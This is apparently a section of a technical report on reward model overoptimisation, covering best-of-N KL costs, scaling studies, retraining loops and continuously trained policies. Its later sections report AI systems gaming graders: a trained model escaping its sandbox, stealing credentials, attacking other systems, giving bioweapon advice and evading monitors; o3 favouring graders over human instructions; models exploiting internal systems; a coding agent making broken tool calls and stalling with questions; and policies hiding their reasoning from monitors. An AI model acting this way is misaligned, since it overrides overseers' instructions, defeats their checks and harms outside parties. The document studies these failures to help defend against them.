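### What best-of-N costs in KL divergence

If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-N depends only on N. The winner's percentile has density N u^(N−1), while a random answer's percentile has density 1, so

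KL = ∫ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This comes to about 1.8 nats at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) If answers can repeat or tie, the formula gives an upper limit. A policy that always writes the same answer has a KL divergence of zero, however many times the system samples it.

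Because of this slow growth, the fitted curve for true reward falls very gradually after its peak as N increases. If the peak were at N = 1,000, the curve would return to its starting level only at about 50 billion candidates. But the 2022 experiments all used GPT-3 models and the same set of instruction prompts, so a developer can't assume that the same smooth curve applies to a new task.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-N does. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas doubling the KL divergence of best-of-N requires roughly squaring the number of candidates. Each training update also starts from the policy that the previous one produced, so small changes can accumulate without a fixed limit. This is how a policy trained on a PRM could end up writing one empty sentence for every problem, an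 answer that best-of-N would hardly ever find.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily do more harm than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in score. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because a policy can change a great deal in ways that don't affect the reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward instead, the true rewards were much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and true reward at first, but its true reward eventually reached a higher peak.

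Developers often penalise KL divergence to control training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, because it did not improve the true reward at any given KL divergence. They note that this result may depend on their settings. They also don't expect their formulas to cover a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, because the models they tested were too weak to do this. The experiments had no outside attacker, so the curves describe only ordinary optimisation.

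### Later tests of the 2022 formulas

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning formula for overoptimisation to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in true reward and may have made it worse. Overoptimisation can therefore occur in training without a separate reward model, whereas a live exploit of a scorer requires the system to use one.

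Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made reward models more robust, but they found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows with √K, which matches the early rise in the 2022 curves. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N grows like ln N, the useful number of candidates can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

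The theory explains why the true reward has an upper limit, but not why it falls under stronger optimisation. The proof assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of its data, and optimising harder against such a model would never lower the expected true reward.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the true rewards, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain from best-of-N grew roughly with √ln M. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They got similar results by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers, an idealised version of reinforcement learning. But reweighting can't produce an answer outside the sample, and they leave actual policy training and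 human preferences to future work.

### Effects beyond the scored task

Selecting outputs during use doesn't teach the policy anything, whereas training does, and the policy may apply what it learns to other tasks. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production training environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned to exploit them, and its behaviour got worse elsewhere too. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in the simulations.

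The model still appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training could plausibly have contributed to recent real-world cybersecurity incidents.

The team chose faulty environments on purpose, so the study indicates what might happen without precautions, not what a normal training run produces. Comparing the trained model with the starting model also can't, by itself, separate the effect of reward hacking from the effect of the additional reinforcement learning, though best-of-N couldn't have had either effect.

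A separate experiment suggests that training can strengthen a model's preference for its grader over human instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed when human instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded.

A live exploit can still have lasting effects if the system acts on its output. If an exploit makes a robot collide with something, for example, fixing the scorer afterwards won't undo the collision. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot models that use safety and task scores to choose among candidate actions. As the number of candidates grew, the system increasingly chose actions with inflated scores.

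### Finding and repairing a fault

A live selector can record every candidate and its score. An operator can then ask people to compare the winner with a random candidate from the same query, to measure on real traffic whether selection helps. To make a similar comparison after training, a developer has to generate new answers with an earlier version of the policy. There is little evidence on how often operators of live reward models make such checks or what they find.

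Detailed training records don't guarantee that a developer will notice reward hacking. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, and the company found out only when the system crashed. In its assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

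If the reward during training depends on a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning, the policy can learn to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. A live monitor doesn't have this effect, provided its verdicts stay out of the policy's training data and context.

Correcting a reward model takes the same work whether developers use it live or in training. Until the model is corrected, though, the operator of a live selector can lower N or return a random candidate, starting with the next query. This isn't an option where the scorer is an essential safety check. Softer selection may also achieve little. In the robot tests with 75 candidates and one type of scoring error, it raised safe completion from 44.5% to 45.8% and cut safety violations from 9.8% to 8.2%. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of error.

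One remedy for reward hacking in training would serve no purpose in selection. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to hard-code the answers that tests expect. This makes the policy less likely to learn the behaviour as a general habit, so the behaviour is less common when the request is absent. The method reduces the damage from an exploit without removing the exploit, and Rogero notes that other researchers have found gaps in the method.

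During training, the policy can adapt to repairs. OpenAI revoked its models' administrator access to the internal system, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Once training ends, the policy can adapt only within its context, by in-context reward hacking. After release, attackers can keep adapting to a live scorer, as the participants in Anthropic's public demo did, and people can still search for prompts that trigger a habit the policy learned earlier.

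### Selected outputs as training data

If a developer trains a policy on outputs that a reward model selected, the policy can learn to produce live exploits more often. Suppose the developer trains the policy to imitate the best of four answers to each prompt, then repeats the process with the new policy. With perfect imitation and an unchanged reward model, each round multiplies the effective number of candidates by four, so five rounds have the same effect as best-of-1,024 on the original policy. An exploit that starts in 0.1% of answers and always gets the top score would appear in 0.4% after one round, 6% after three and 64% after five.

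The operator would never have compared more than four answers at a time, so N would be a very misleading measure of the total optimisation. In practice, imperfect imitation would change these numbers, but Chai's planned retraining loop would have had the same general structure.

Training a new reward model for each round should help. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a total distance d into k rounds would add β d ln k to the true reward. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances from each round add up to d. They didn't test this prediction, and the formula must fail for very large k.

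OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless habit that spread through training. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The models' mentions of goblins then rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality, although the reward applied only to training with it. OpenAI thinks later training may have reinforced the habit by reusing outputs that contained it.

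The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Goblins were therefore about 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the faulty reward. If the company had used that reward only to choose among answers for Nerdy users, the bias would have stayed in those users' chats and ended when the company switched off the reward.

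### One reward model for both jobs

A developer may train a policy on a reward model and then use the same reward model to rank the policy's answers. Training makes the policy more likely to give answers that the reward model overrates, and selection makes those answers more likely still. If training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(λ₁ × score) and selection multiplies it by exp(λ₂ × score), the combined factor is exp((λ₁ + λ₂) × score), before rescaling.

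The worked example for best-of-N shows how this can change the best setting. The original policy wrote 79% ordinary answers, 20% good ones and 1% exploits, with proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose training multiplies each probability by exp(score) and rescales the results. The policy now writes 56% ordinary answers, 39% good ones and 5% exploits, and a single answer's expected true reward rises from 0.60 to 0.67. But the best N falls from 11 to 3, where the expected true reward is 0.76. At N = 11, it is only 0.55, which is worse than with no selection.

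A developer would therefore need to choose N again after every round of training. A separate reward model for ranking could catch some of the exploits the policy had learned, as long as it didn't share the errors behind them. Sparrow did well with the same kinds of reward model for both training and ranking, but its results don't show whether an independent ranker would have done better. A direct test would be to train one policy and compare its performance under attack with a shared ranker and with an independent one.

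### Policies that change during use

Some companies keep training a model while people use it. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' interactions and produces a new version every five hours. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of Cursor's post, reports that 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' projects after this training. It also reports that Composer learned two exploits, making broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

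In a system like this, an exploit that works on one user can affect the answers that other users receive later the same day. A fix can reach them just as quickly. An organised group might be able to steer the policy and see the effects within hours, though the evidence from Cursor involves accidental exploits, not deliberate attacks.

A policy that learns to please graders in training can keep doing so in live use, even once it is fixed. OpenAI defines "reward-seeking" as modelling a grader and acting on what that grader seems to reward. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. Several frontier models reasoned about their graders during training without special prompting. The model that Qi and colleagues trained repeatedly tried to evade the monitoring used in deployment so that it could cheat on a task. Those attempts targeted a safety monitor,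 and it is unclear how well such a policy would do against a reward model that ranks its answers.
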